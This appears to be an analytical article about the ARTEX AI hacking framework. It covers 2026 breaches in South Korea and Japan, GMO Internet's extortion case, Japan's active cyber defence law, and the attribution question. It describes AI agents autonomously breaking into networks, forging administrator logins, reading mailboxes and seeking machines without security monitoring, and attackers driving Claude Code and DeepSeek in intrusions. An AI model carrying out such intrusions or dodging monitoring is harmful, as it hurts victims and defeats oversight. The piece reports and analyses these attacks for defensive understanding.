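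A narrow exemption would address some of these objections. Banks could let outside models examine their public-facing services, which attackers can examine anyway, and keep customer databases disconnected. They could also run a model with published weights inside the separated network, although it might be less capable than the best commercial ones. A narrow exemption seems to suit these breaches better than a general relaxation, since the known entry points were at the edge of the banks' networks. The authorities are discussing cybersecurity uses specifically, but the chairman gave no details of what banks would be allowed to connect.

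### Tokyo's response to the breaches and the report

Japan's first advice came on 6 October, when the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, asked the public to stop reusing passwords and to turn on multi-factor authentication, as 林 (2026) reported in *相次ぐ不正アクセス受け、古川デジタル相がコメント*. Two days later he called a meeting of ministries and agencies.

The National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates policy from within the Cabinet Secretariat, followed on 9 October with guidance for businesses that hold large amounts of personal data or sensitive information. ScanNetSecurity's *内閣官房国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい等の事案を踏まえた対応について発表* (2026) reports that the office had confirmed several thefts through flawed web systems, suppliers and poorly managed data. The office told businesses to install updates promptly, shut down systems they no longer used, keep checking contractors after signing the contract, and delete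 data they no longer needed. If the kitchenware shop in the earlier example had deleted its old customers' records, an intruder could have stolen less, though the deletion would not have kept the intruder out.

These measures all came before GMO Ierae's report of 19 October, so they can't be responses to it. Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, issued guidance even before Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July. According to 24matins, the agency told financial institutions in May to prepare for an increase in vulnerabilities and encouraged them to use AI in their defences.

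On 5 November the National Cybersecurity Office issued further advice on basic protection for websites and mobile apps, which fits JPCERT/CC's finding that attackers had been using the interfaces behind smartphone apps. A day later ministers adopted an emergency package that covered basic protection (including with AI), better intelligence and investigation, a more strategic response to attacks, and help for victims. Furukawa said on 10 November that many victims had failed to take basic precautions, according to *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」* (2026), an article on the news site 日本時事新聞. His South Korean counterpart at the FSC gave a similar explanation.

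In their reported remarks, none of these officials confirmed that ARTEX was on the server GMO Ierae had examined or endorsed the firm's claim that one group was behind several of the breaches. They may have had no view, or the police may have wanted to keep quiet about servers they were investigating. GMO Ierae had given its information to law enforcement, but what investigators did with it is not publicly known. The measures are useful either way, because updates and better passwords help against both ARTEX and a person using a script.

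### China's part

Before GMO Ierae published its report, the Chinese foreign ministry had said it was not familiar with the South Korean case. That statement was therefore not a response to the report. GMO Ierae also had not accused anyone in China, so Beijing had little to deny.

Practical help from Chinese authorities would matter more than a statement. The Hong Kong police could ask who rented the Korean attacker's main server, and mainland investigators could check whether the man described in the résumé existed. Press accounts of the South Korean inquiry up to 8 October mention no such cooperation, though police often keep such requests confidential while a case is open.

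### The attack on GMO Internet

GMO Internet's Onamae.com Desktop Cloud service rents Windows servers to traders who want to run automated currency-trading programs day and night, as Stan (2026) explains in *GMO asks Japan to use new cyber defence powers after hack*. Intruders planted malicious software on some of these servers, which may have exposed the trading account passwords that customers had stored there. The attack may have affected up to 26,739 servers. From 21 October, customers reported trades that they had not made.

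GMO shut the service down that day and received an email demanding about ¥8 billion, roughly $50 million. The attackers threatened to keep placing orders through customers' accounts at more than 70 securities and currency-trading firms in Japan and abroad, to publish customer and company data, and to launch a ransomware attack. GMO went to the police on 22 October. It refused to pay, reasoning that paying would not guarantee that the attackers deleted the data or stopped misusing it.

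The threat to the brokers made this more serious than an ordinary data leak, because an intruder with a customer's trading password can lose the customer's money in minutes, even without being able to withdraw it. GMO asked exchanges and brokers to block connections from its service and end all active sessions. One broker, OANDA Japan, briefly held withdrawals for a security check. These steps could stop orders sent through GMO's servers, but an attacker who had copied a password could still use it from another computer until the customer changed it.

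GMO offered every current customer ¥5,000 (about $32), whether or not they had lost money, and promised to compensate losses and provide a replacement service. Its staff also travelled around the country to collect customers' own computers for examination. The attackers had set a deadline of noon on 27 October for publishing the data and launching the ransomware. That morning, GMOインターネットグループ's *【重要】「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」への不正アクセスに関する現在の対応について（第8報）* (2026) told customers to back up their files, disconnect their computers from the network, turn them off and unplug them.

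This advice seems extreme for an attack on rented servers, but the attackers' own account of the break-in may explain it. They wrote on their website that all the servers shared an administrator account and that, when customers connected to a rented server, the drives of their home computers became visible to it by default. 岡田 (2026), in *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ、国に「能動的サイバー防御」要請*, reported these claims but noted that nobody could confirm them because GMO had not disclosed the weakness. If the claims are true, the intruders could have used one administrator's password to get into thousands of servers and, from there, reach files on customers' home computers.

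Masatoshi Kumagai, the head of GMO Internet Group, admitted on 25 October that the group's own security experts had warned the team running the service about problems before the attack. He wrote that the team had begun to act, but not thoroughly or quickly enough. He did not describe the problems. The admission was awkward for a group that sells security testing, though failing to act on a warning in time is more a management problem than a technical one.

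After GMO refused to pay, the attackers published personal details that appeared to belong to one of its customers. GMO had warned that anything they published might be partly false. On 28 October, after working with other companies to deal with the website carrying the details, GMO said the site was down. It confirmed this at about 4 a.m., according to *Japan's GMO Internet Confirms Attacker Site Taken Down* (2026), a report from the news agency Jiji Press. Anyone who had already copied the details could still have them.

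### No established link with ARTEX

By 28 October, GMO had not publicly linked ARTEX to this intrusion, according to 24matins. Kumagai blamed the spread of AI more generally. He wrote that an AI could now search for weaknesses and break in when given simple instructions, and described the attack on his company as a symbol of that change. But critics quoted by 岡田 pointed out that he had offered no evidence that the intruders had used AI.

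The attackers' description of the breach does not show whether they used ARTEX either. ARTEX could have found a shared administrator account, but so could a patient person, a conventional scanner or a dishonest customer who had rented one of the servers. GMO Ierae had examined an ARTEX server aimed at Japanese companies, so it was well placed to look for a match between an agent's records and GMO's logs.

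There is no public evidence that the attack was revenge for GMO Ierae's report, though it came to light two days later. The intruders may have been inside GMO's systems well before 19 October, and the ransom they demanded is a sufficient motive.

### What active cyber defence allows

On 24 October GMO asked the government to use active cyber defence against the attackers. It said in a stock exchange filing that it wanted state agencies to trace, block and neutralise the attackers' infrastructure, and that this would be the first use of the new powers.

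Japan's parliament passed the underlying law in 2025, along with a second law amending existing ones. Parts of the scheme took effect on 1 October 2026, as INTERNET Watch reported in *本日から関連法施行、「能動的サイバー防御」で何が変わる？* (2026). The engineer Jxck divides the scheme into three parts in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026).

| Part | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public-private cooperation | Designated infrastructure operators register their systems and report incidents; the government shares information about threats | In force since 1 October 2026 |
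| Access and neutralisation | Police, and in some cases the Self-Defense Forces, can enter attackers' servers and disable them | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Use of communications data | The government can collect and analyse certain traffic with a foreign origin or destination | Due by November 2027 |

GMO's request concerned the second part. The police normally carry out these operations, even when the server is abroad. The Self-Defense Forces can join them against sophisticated, organised attacks backed by a foreign government. Jxck compares the police power to an officer's existing power to disarm someone waving a knife without a warrant or prior notice. Specially trained police must normally get approval from an independent oversight commission before they enter a server, but in an emergency they can act first and notify the commission afterwards.

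The United States carried out a similar operation against Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that it says the Chinese state supports. The group had infected ordinary people's old routers and used them to hide its activity. American officials entered the routers remotely and deleted the malicious software. One difficulty with neutralisation is that, as in this case, the machine an attack comes from often belongs to somebody who has done nothing wrong.

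Private companies gained no right to break into attackers' servers. Japan's law against unauthorised access is unchanged, so a company that did this would risk committing a crime. GMO Ierae could investigate the ARTEX server and report it to the police, but it could not lawfully hack the server to shut it down.

### The argument over GMO's request

Jxck objects that there is no procedure for making such a request, and argues that a hacked company should go to the police and let them choose the method, just as a burglary victim reports the crime and the police decide whether to search a house or set up a roadblock. Critics also pointed out that GMO is not one of the infrastructure operators designated under the law. These operators include electricity and railway companies and some internet businesses, such as LINE Yahoo and PayPay.

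Kumagai replied that he knew both things. He wanted the government to consider the effect on the public, not just the company's formal category. In his view, the attackers were holding people's financial assets hostage through a service connected to more than 70 firms. Many people on social media thought he was trying to turn his company's mistakes into a national problem, and relatively few defended him.

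His point about formal categories has some merit, because an attack on a small supplier that hundreds of important businesses depend on can do more harm than one on a designated operator. But it is less clear what neutralisation would have achieved here. It might have interrupted the fraudulent trades if they all came from one known server, but it could not have recovered passwords the attackers had already copied. GMO and the brokers could also cut off the affected service themselves. Disabling a server too early can destroy evidence of who was using it.

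Nobody outside the government can say whether the police used the powers. Jxck writes that the authorities do not announce these operations, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way. GMO said it had worked with other companies and confirmed that the domains of the attackers' website and its copies were suspended. The website's removal is not evidence that the police used the powers, because the companies that manage domain names can suspend them without help from the police or the military.

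### The request to block the website

In a document dated 27 October, the communications ministry asked telecommunications companies, through four industry associations, to block access to the website carrying the customer's details (林, 2026, *総務省、GMO攻撃者サイトの「ブロッキング」を通信各社に要請*). It cited the risk that criminals would misuse the information. Jiji's English report, *Japan Govt Seeks Website Block after GMO Cyberattack* (2026), described the target as a website "believed to be behind a cyberattack", which makes it sound like an attack server. Blocking a page of leaked data would limit further harm to the customer, but it would not stop an intrusion.

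Blocking is contentious in Japan because article 21 of the constitution protects the secrecy of communications. To block a site that few people try to open, a telecommunications company has to check which sites all its users are trying to reach. An executive at one large company told the Yomiuri newspaper that it was hard to decide whether to comply.

The companies would not say whether they had blocked the site. The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said on 29 October that the government was in contact with the companies but declined to discuss specific measures in an ongoing case. The Nikkei newspaper concluded that no blocking took place, because the site had already gone offline.

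### From powers to proposals

Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, said on 27 October that the new system might already be obsolete. The law behind it had been in force for less than four weeks, and its provisions on communications data had not yet taken effect. *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起* (2026), from 日本時事新聞, reports that he cited the attack on GMO and proposed an "Active Cyber Defence 2.0". He argued that attackers' AI has no restrictions and will outmatch defenders' AI.

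On 6 November the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told Furukawa to consider amending the law so that the government could gather more information about attacks on Japan. She also asked for a way for the National Cybersecurity Office to detect suspicious traffic aimed at private companies, not just government bodies. Most of the victims of the September and October breaches were private companies. She wanted infrastructure operators to report incidents within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest.

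The provisions due by November 2027 cover messages that enter or leave Japan, or pass through it between two foreign points. The most disputed proposal came from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which said on 20 October that the government should consider also using traffic that stays inside Japan if foreign-related traffic proved insufficient.

Suppose an operator in another country rents a server in Osaka and uses it to attack the kitchenware shop, also in Japan. The operator's instructions to the server cross the border, so the government could collect them under the new provisions if it suspected an attack. The server's requests to the shop stay within Japan, so the government could not collect those. This gap matters because an attacker who switches among hundreds of addresses can easily include some in Japan.

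Closing it would mean collecting a lot of ordinary Japanese communication. The existing provisions limit the intrusion with automatic filtering, which must use at least two conditions, such as an address connected with attacks. The government must delete whatever the filter does not select and replace personal identifiers such as email addresses with codes. Asked about domestic traffic on 10 November, Furukawa said that the government was only beginning to consider it and that nobody yet had experience running the foreign part of the system. He also suggested bringing more companies into the council through which government and business share information. That would help in the Osaka example, since the shop could hand over its existing record of the requests it received.

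On 10 November, the communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, announced that experts would study how telecommunications companies could restrict access to prevent attacks without violating the secrecy of communications. The group was due to start work in late November, give interim conclusions early in 2027 and finish its report that year, according to *総務省、通信事業者のサイバー攻撃「アクセス抑止」を検討へ* (2026), another 日本時事新聞 article.

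Takaichi told an international meeting on AI security on 9 November that her government would also re-examine Japan's AI law and related rules, and a working group had started on this at the end of October. Furukawa did not mention ARTEX or any specific limits on penetration-testing tools when describing the review.

These Japanese measures include no arrests, sanctions or joint steps with South Korea. On 27 November, GMO returned to the idea of stopping attacks at their source with its "Cyber Aegis" plan, which proposes blocking attack sources abroad and giving away protective software. 日本時事新聞's *GMO「サイバー・イージス構想」発表* (2026) reports that the first product was a public dashboard of the attacks GMO observes.

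## Later ARTEX findings and the question of a single attacker

On 19 October, Daiki Fukumori of GMO Ierae seemed to suggest that one group might have attacked both Japan and South Korea. Few other intruders were publicly known to use ARTEX at the time, but over the next six weeks Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Amazon and the FBI described many more. These findings made the use of ARTEX in both countries weaker evidence of a single attacker.

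### VAPOR PANDA's espionage campaign

The most detailed of these accounts is CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October. VAPOR PANDA is CrowdStrike's name for a group that it ties to China and first identified in February 2021. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the group overlaps with one that Trend Micro calls Earth Estries. The activity began on 17 October, and over 11 days a single ARTEX server attacked organisations in at least 14 countries.

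The targets were typical of espionage, including foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and telecommunications companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. One operation targeted 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that the intruders worked extensively inside the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably got into a third.

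It is less clear how many of the 200 targets the group broke into. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY. It also saw them trying passwords or scanning for credentials at 12 or more others. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) cites press comments that about 70 per cent of targets, or around 140 organisations, showed "confirmed or moderate-confidence" evidence of intrusion. Both figures can be right if most of the 140 are moderate-confidence cases, but nine is the safer figure.

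CrowdStrike's evidence came from the attackers' server, as it had in the South Korean case. The server intermittently exposed its tools, lists of targets and transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts contain orders in Chinese, labelled "human instruction" and stamped with China Standard Time. The time stamps are modest evidence of the attackers' location, because they depend on a computer's settings and Taiwan and Singapore keep the same time.

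The material the operator gave the agents is more revealing. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory, which contained authentication keys that apparently nobody had changed since. An agent used the keys to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes. It then combined remote-access settings from a user's sent mail with a key that reportedly came from a May 2024 leak. An operator with such files has been collecting them for years or works with people who have, whereas the attacker in the Korean case had to ask an AI agent where people sell stolen Korean data.

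VAPOR PANDA ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. According to Trent, the rate was more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing.

The operator also told the agents to look for Windows machines without Falcon, CrowdStrike's security product. This claim is good publicity for Falcon, but it is plausible because intruders have good reason to prefer unmonitored machines.

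Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor BleepingComputer's article about it cites confirmation from a government or a victim. The Hacker News calls the attackers "state-sponsored", while Bot Mutiny uses the vaguer term "China-nexus". The choice of targets and the old Greek files make a link to a state quite likely, but they don't show who ordered the attacks.

The press accounts of CrowdStrike's findings mention no address, file or account that connects this server with the Korean or Japanese ones. CrowdStrike said it had not seen VAPOR PANDA use AI-driven tools before, though it had examined the Korean attacker's files three weeks earlier, so it evidently did not think that attacker belonged to VAPOR PANDA. The dates don't suggest a connection either, since the espionage campaign began more than two weeks after the first Korean banks reported breaches, when ARTEX was already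 famous.

### Other users of ARTEX

CrowdStrike treats the VAPOR PANDA campaign as separate from the one described in Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). That post, from 21 October, describes Storm-0940's attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The intruders got into ConnectWise's cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' accounts.

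Storm-3358, the criminal group in Cambodia, is more like the Korean attacker because it is after money. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) says the group's ARTEX attacks on financial organisations began in October. By 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups. The four new ones were Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, which Microsoft links to the Chinese state, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, which it links to North Korea. Adding up the companies' lists would probably count some people twice, since researchers have described Earth Estries and Salt Typhoon as overlapping.

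Amazon found "disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups" using ARTEX, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). One operation stole keys that give access to AI models, then used them to obtain computing for further thefts. Another used live deepfakes to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

A Dutch case is closer in time to the first Japanese and Korean breaches. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which warns organisations about security holes, said ARTEX was behind an attack on its network in September. Bot Mutiny, citing BleepingComputer, reports that the attack took 12 minutes from first access to full control of a system and involved more than 450,000 requests. The institute attributed the attack to an AI agent acting autonomously.

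Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints much of the FBI's alert of 13 November, which refers to "a variety of malicious cyber actors" using ARTEX. The FBI called the Korean attacks financially motivated and did not suggest that the same attacker was behind the other campaigns it described. However, the alert is not independent confirmation. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) points out that most of the detail about individual cases comes from companies, including CrowdStrike on the Korean attacks.

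YAC News also corrects the description of ARTEX's author as unidentified. The Wall Street Journal has named the owner of the Autumn-27 account as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer. This supports describing ARTEX as Chinese-developed but does not connect the author to any attack.

Some of the later coverage makes the Japanese and Korean cases look more alike than they were. Greig's article on the FBI alert and his later *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) both refer to attacks on "South Korean and Japanese financial institutions". But Fukumori had listed insurance and finance as the main targets of only one of his seven servers, and it was not the one where he had confirmed ARTEX. Readers who believe both campaigns targeted banks will naturally find a single attacker more likely. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including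 Salt Typhoon* (2026) also wrongly names ThreatBook as the developer of ARTEX. ThreatBook owned a different tool, CyberStrikeAI.

No known published research directly tests Fukumori's claim about one group. The later findings bear on it indirectly, by showing who else had the tool and how other attackers behaved.

### Attacks on Japan that did not depend on ARTEX

In *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, Paganini (2026) wrote on 28 October that AI was helping attackers work on a larger scale, but that they still got in because of old systems and weak security. His article almost certainly retells Trend Micro's "Not only ARTEX", which had appeared five days earlier and also covered three sets of attack infrastructure aimed at Japan, so the two are best counted as one piece of research.

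Fukumori thought one group was behind the six other servers he identified because attackers had used them, with AI, against mainly Japanese companies. The three operations Trend Micro described also fit that pattern, so it can point to a single group only if the same people ran those operations too.

### An earlier campaign with Claude Code and DeepSeek

The combination of software in the Korean case also appeared in another campaign. In June 2026 researchers at Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' infrastructure, found a live campaign while following servers for TencShell, a known command-and-control tool. According to thenote.app's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, a short notice of Hunt.io's study, the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek to break into government systems and target financial firms.

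Deepwatch, another security company, describes what appears to be the same campaign. The campaign used DeepSeek for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Deepwatch reports an attribution "with high confidence" to "suspected" Chinese state-sponsored operators, so it is unclear how firm the judgement is.

The Korean attacker's main server was also in Hong Kong and also held Claude Code sessions and settings for DeepSeek. These similarities are weak evidence of a link between the two cases, because they are common and the June campaign came before ARTEX was released. Bot Mutiny mentions a WIRED report that CrowdStrike had found four other groups using Claude and DeepSeek in attacks between May and August. The choice of software is also poor evidence of motive, since one set of users seems to have been spying on governments and the other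 was a person wondering where to sell bank data.

Hunt.io also had a stronger link between its servers. One distinctive header, part of a web server's reply, on an unusual port led its researchers to 13 servers in Hong Kong. Fukumori gave no comparable detail shared by his seven servers. A header can still mislead, since two people who install the same package may get the same one, but a rare header narrows down the possible operators much more than AI use and a focus on Japan do.

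### The case for one attacker and its rivals

Fukumori did not set out a formal argument that one attacker was behind both campaigns. His post and CrowdStrike's findings together suggest one with four premises:

1. The attackers in both countries used ARTEX.
2. The attacks happened at about the same time.
3. Each campaign concentrated on one country and a few industries.
4. Each campaign had its own server.

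At least three other explanations could account for the same facts. Unrelated criminals may have downloaded the same free tool. Two attackers may have been customers of the same seller, who supplied the software, the servers or access to models. Or a state-linked group may have carried out one of the campaigns, with somebody else behind the other. (If a state-linked group carried out both, there was a single attacker after all, though a different kind from the one CrowdStrike described.)

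There is decent evidence that people sell ARTEX. The FBI mentions a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO, and Greig reports that at least one Chinese company sells access to a version of the tool. Alum (2026) writes in *Artex AI attack consoles* that many of the 1,465 exposed consoles found by the internet-scanning company Censys were on "templated rented hosting", meaning servers set up from a common pattern. It is unclear whether anyone was selling ARTEX in September, when the original was still free. Paying customers would have been more likely to want a working server and model access than the code.

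Suppose a dealer rents out servers that come with ARTEX, a file of Chinese instructions and a shared DeepSeek account. One customer attacks the kitchenware shop from the earlier example and another attacks the bookshop. Investigators would find the same version of ARTEX, the same instructions and the same account on both servers, even though the two attackers did not know each other.

### How much the shared tool proves

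The weight of the first premise depends on how common ARTEX was. The following example is illustrative, because nobody has measured any of its quantities.

Suppose that before anyone examined the Japanese server, there was a 10 per cent chance that one operator was behind both campaigns. Among 1,000 pairs of campaigns like these two, one operator would be behind both in 100 pairs, and the attackers would be unrelated in the other 900. For simplicity, this example assumes that an operator behind both campaigns always uses ARTEX.

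If 1 in 4 comparable attackers use ARTEX, the second attacker will have it by coincidence in 225 of those 900 pairs. ARTEX will then be found in 325 pairs, 100 of which have a single operator, so finding it raises the chance of a single operator from 10 to about 31 per cent. If only 1 in 50 comparable attackers use it, there will be just 18 coincidental matches, and the chance rises to 100 in 118, or about 85 per cent.

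Bayes' rule gives the new chance as *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*), where *p* is the starting chance and *s* is the share of comparable attackers who use ARTEX.

| Share of comparable attackers using ARTEX | Chance of one operator, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 85% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% |
| 1 in 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 2 | 18% |

The relevant figure is the share of comparable attackers who were using ARTEX when the Japanese server was set up, and Fukumori gave no date for that. Intezer counted far fewer ARTEX consoles before 8 October than afterwards, but calculating the share would also require knowing how many comparable attackers were using something else.

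VAPOR PANDA's use of the tool raises the share by an unknown amount. An established spying group with its own malware had adopted ARTEX within three months of its release, so less well-equipped intruders had probably adopted it too. By itself, though, VAPOR PANDA adds only one user. Its known ARTEX campaign began on 17 October, too late to show much about September, and a group that breaks into foreign ministries isn't a close comparison for someone attacking gift-card sites. Storm-3358 is a closer match in motive, as is the Dutch attack in timing.

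Together, these cases make 1 in 50 look too low for late October, though they don't establish 1 in 4 for any date. Popular alternatives lower the share. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes attackers using another AI framework, CyberStrike, and the PentAGI project had hundreds of exposed installations.

The example also assumes that GMO Ierae examined only one server. If the team had instead examined ten servers belonging to ten unrelated attackers, the chance of finding ARTEX on at least one would be about 18 per cent, even if only 1 in 50 attackers used it. The 85 per cent in the table would then fall to about 38 per cent. If the team had searched the internet for ARTEX consoles and picked one with Japanese targets, the presence of ARTEX would be no evidence for a single operator, and the chance of there being one would stay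 at 10 per cent. Fukumori's account suggests that his team started from a breach, which is better for his case, but he did not say how many servers it had examined.

A match would also be slightly weaker evidence of a single operator if that operator did not always use the same tool. If there were only an 80 per cent chance that a single operator would have used ARTEX in Japan, the results would fall from 31 to 26 per cent and from 85 to 82 per cent.

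All of these figures are for unrelated attackers who chose their tools separately. Two customers of one dealer would almost certainly have the same tool, so a match does not help distinguish a shared dealer from a single operator.

### Timing, targets and servers

The Korean campaign began in late September, and the eight Japanese companies announced leaks in September or October. This overlap is weak evidence of a single attacker, because the announcements don't show when the thefts happened, and anyone who took up ARTEX soon after its release in July would have been active within the same few weeks. The Dutch institute was also attacked in September, and nobody has suggested that the attacker in the Korean campaign was responsible.

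More precise timing could help determine whether one person was behind both sets of attacks. CrowdStrike has the Korean attacker's session histories, and ARTEX's records on the Japanese server might show when its operator gave instructions. If work on Japanese targets regularly stopped minutes before work on Korean banks began, a single attacker would be a natural explanation. But overlapping hours would not rule out a single attacker, because VAPOR PANDA's operator directed several intrusions at once.

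The third premise is that the campaigns were narrow. VAPOR PANDA shows that ARTEX does not force its users to specialise, since one server attacked many industries in at least 14 countries. Narrow targeting is therefore a choice, so it has some value as a clue, but many thieves would make the same choice for ordinary reasons. Someone who knows how to resell Japanese gift codes will keep looking for them, and a dealer might sell lists of targets sorted by country.

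Another difficulty is that the Korean campaign targeted banks, while the lists for the Japanese servers were mostly gift, retail and e-commerce businesses. The theory of one campaign per country and industry can explain this difference, since a new campaign would have new targets. But it could have explained two attacks on banks equally well, as the work of an attacker who specialises in them, so the difference gives the theory little support.

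The targets alone don't rule out state-linked attackers, although stealing loyalty points would be unusual for spies. North Korean state hackers have long stolen money as well as secrets, and Microsoft's list includes two North Korean groups. The Chinese-language prompts make those groups a less likely fit for the South Korean case, and nothing published about the Japanese servers points to North Korea or any other state. VAPOR PANDA is a poor candidate for either campaign, given its usual targets and CrowdStrike's statement about its earlier tools.

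The separate servers are almost no evidence of a single attacker, since unrelated criminals would also have separate servers, as would two customers of a hosting service. VAPOR PANDA ran its campaign from one machine, so using a separate server for each country isn't standard practice among organised ARTEX users.

The four premises also can't simply be added up, because they are not fully independent. A free and effective hacking tool that became popular in early autumn would by itself lead several attackers to use the same software at about the same time, on different servers. ARTEX's popularity could therefore largely explain the shared tool, the similar timing and the separate servers. Only the narrow targeting is partly independent of that popularity, and narrow targeting is common among thieves.

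A single attacker remains possible. CrowdStrike found that one Korean operator reached several banks in a few days, so one person with ARTEX could have carried out the attacks in both countries. Fukumori may also have evidence that he gave only to the police. Based on the public evidence, though, unrelated attackers seem more likely, and a common supplier is a serious possibility.

### When technical clues mislead

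A well-known case from South Korea shows why investigators should be cautious about technical matches. In February 2018 a destructive program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. One part of it contained a block of data that records which programming tools built a file, and this block exactly matched one from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at Kaspersky then noticed that the rest of the program had been built with newer tools than the block recorded. The attackers had copied the block to implicate Lazarus. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

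Investigators could draw the wrong conclusion from ARTEX even without a deliberate forgery like the one in Olympic Destroyer, because thousands of people have the same files for innocent or unrelated reasons. YAC News reports that the security firm ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of copies built on the same core. Two servers running copies from the same uncommon family would be somewhat better evidence of a single attacker than two servers that merely run ARTEX. CrowdStrike and GMO Ierae have not said whether their copies were the same version.

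A tampered, ready-made package of ARTEX on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software, contained a hidden backdoor that let outsiders control the computer running it. People downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 visible installations were running it in early November. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that described the package, found no public report of anyone using the backdoor. But an outsider who did use it could run attacks from another criminal's server or leave files there, and an investigator would then find traces of two people on one console.

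### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish one operator from unrelated attackers or a common supplier. Each has its own way of misleading.

| Evidence | What a match would favour | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared addresses, such as the Japanese server connecting to the Korean attacker's Hong Kong server | One operator or one group | Both attackers may have rented the same relay |
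| Configuration files with the same unusual settings or home-made instructions | One operator or a common supplier | Strangers copy such files, and hosting services install them from templates |
| Model accounts, such as the same access key for DeepSeek | One payer | Resellers share accounts among customers, and thieves use stolen keys |
| Session records in which work on one country's targets continues into work on the other's | One operator | Several people may share a login, and someone with backdoor access could add records |
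| Sales channels, such as one seller offering Korean bank data and Japanese customer lists | One thief or one dealer | A dealer may buy from several thieves |

Session records would probably be the most useful evidence of whether a single attacker was responsible. A dealer can give two customers the same settings, but they will not continue each other's conversations, repeat the same typing mistakes or refer to each other's earlier work. A record that began with a Korean bank and went on to a Japanese shop would make it much less plausible that two attackers had simply used the same supplier.

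Amazon found that ARTEX users were stealing access keys and using them in further attacks, which weakens model accounts as evidence that one attacker was responsible. If the same key appeared on the Korean and Japanese servers, two different attackers might have stolen it from the same innocent company. Investigators would need to know who had paid for the account and where each attacker had used it from.

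The state-linked explanation needs other evidence, such as malware that only a known group has used, tasks that match a government's interests, or payments and orders. BLOODALCHEMY and the old Greek files are clues of this kind in the VAPOR PANDA case. Neither CrowdStrike's account of the Korean attacker nor Fukumori's post describes anything similar.

CrowdStrike and GMO Ierae together probably hold much of the material needed to compare the Korean and Japanese servers, but neither is known to have published a comparison.
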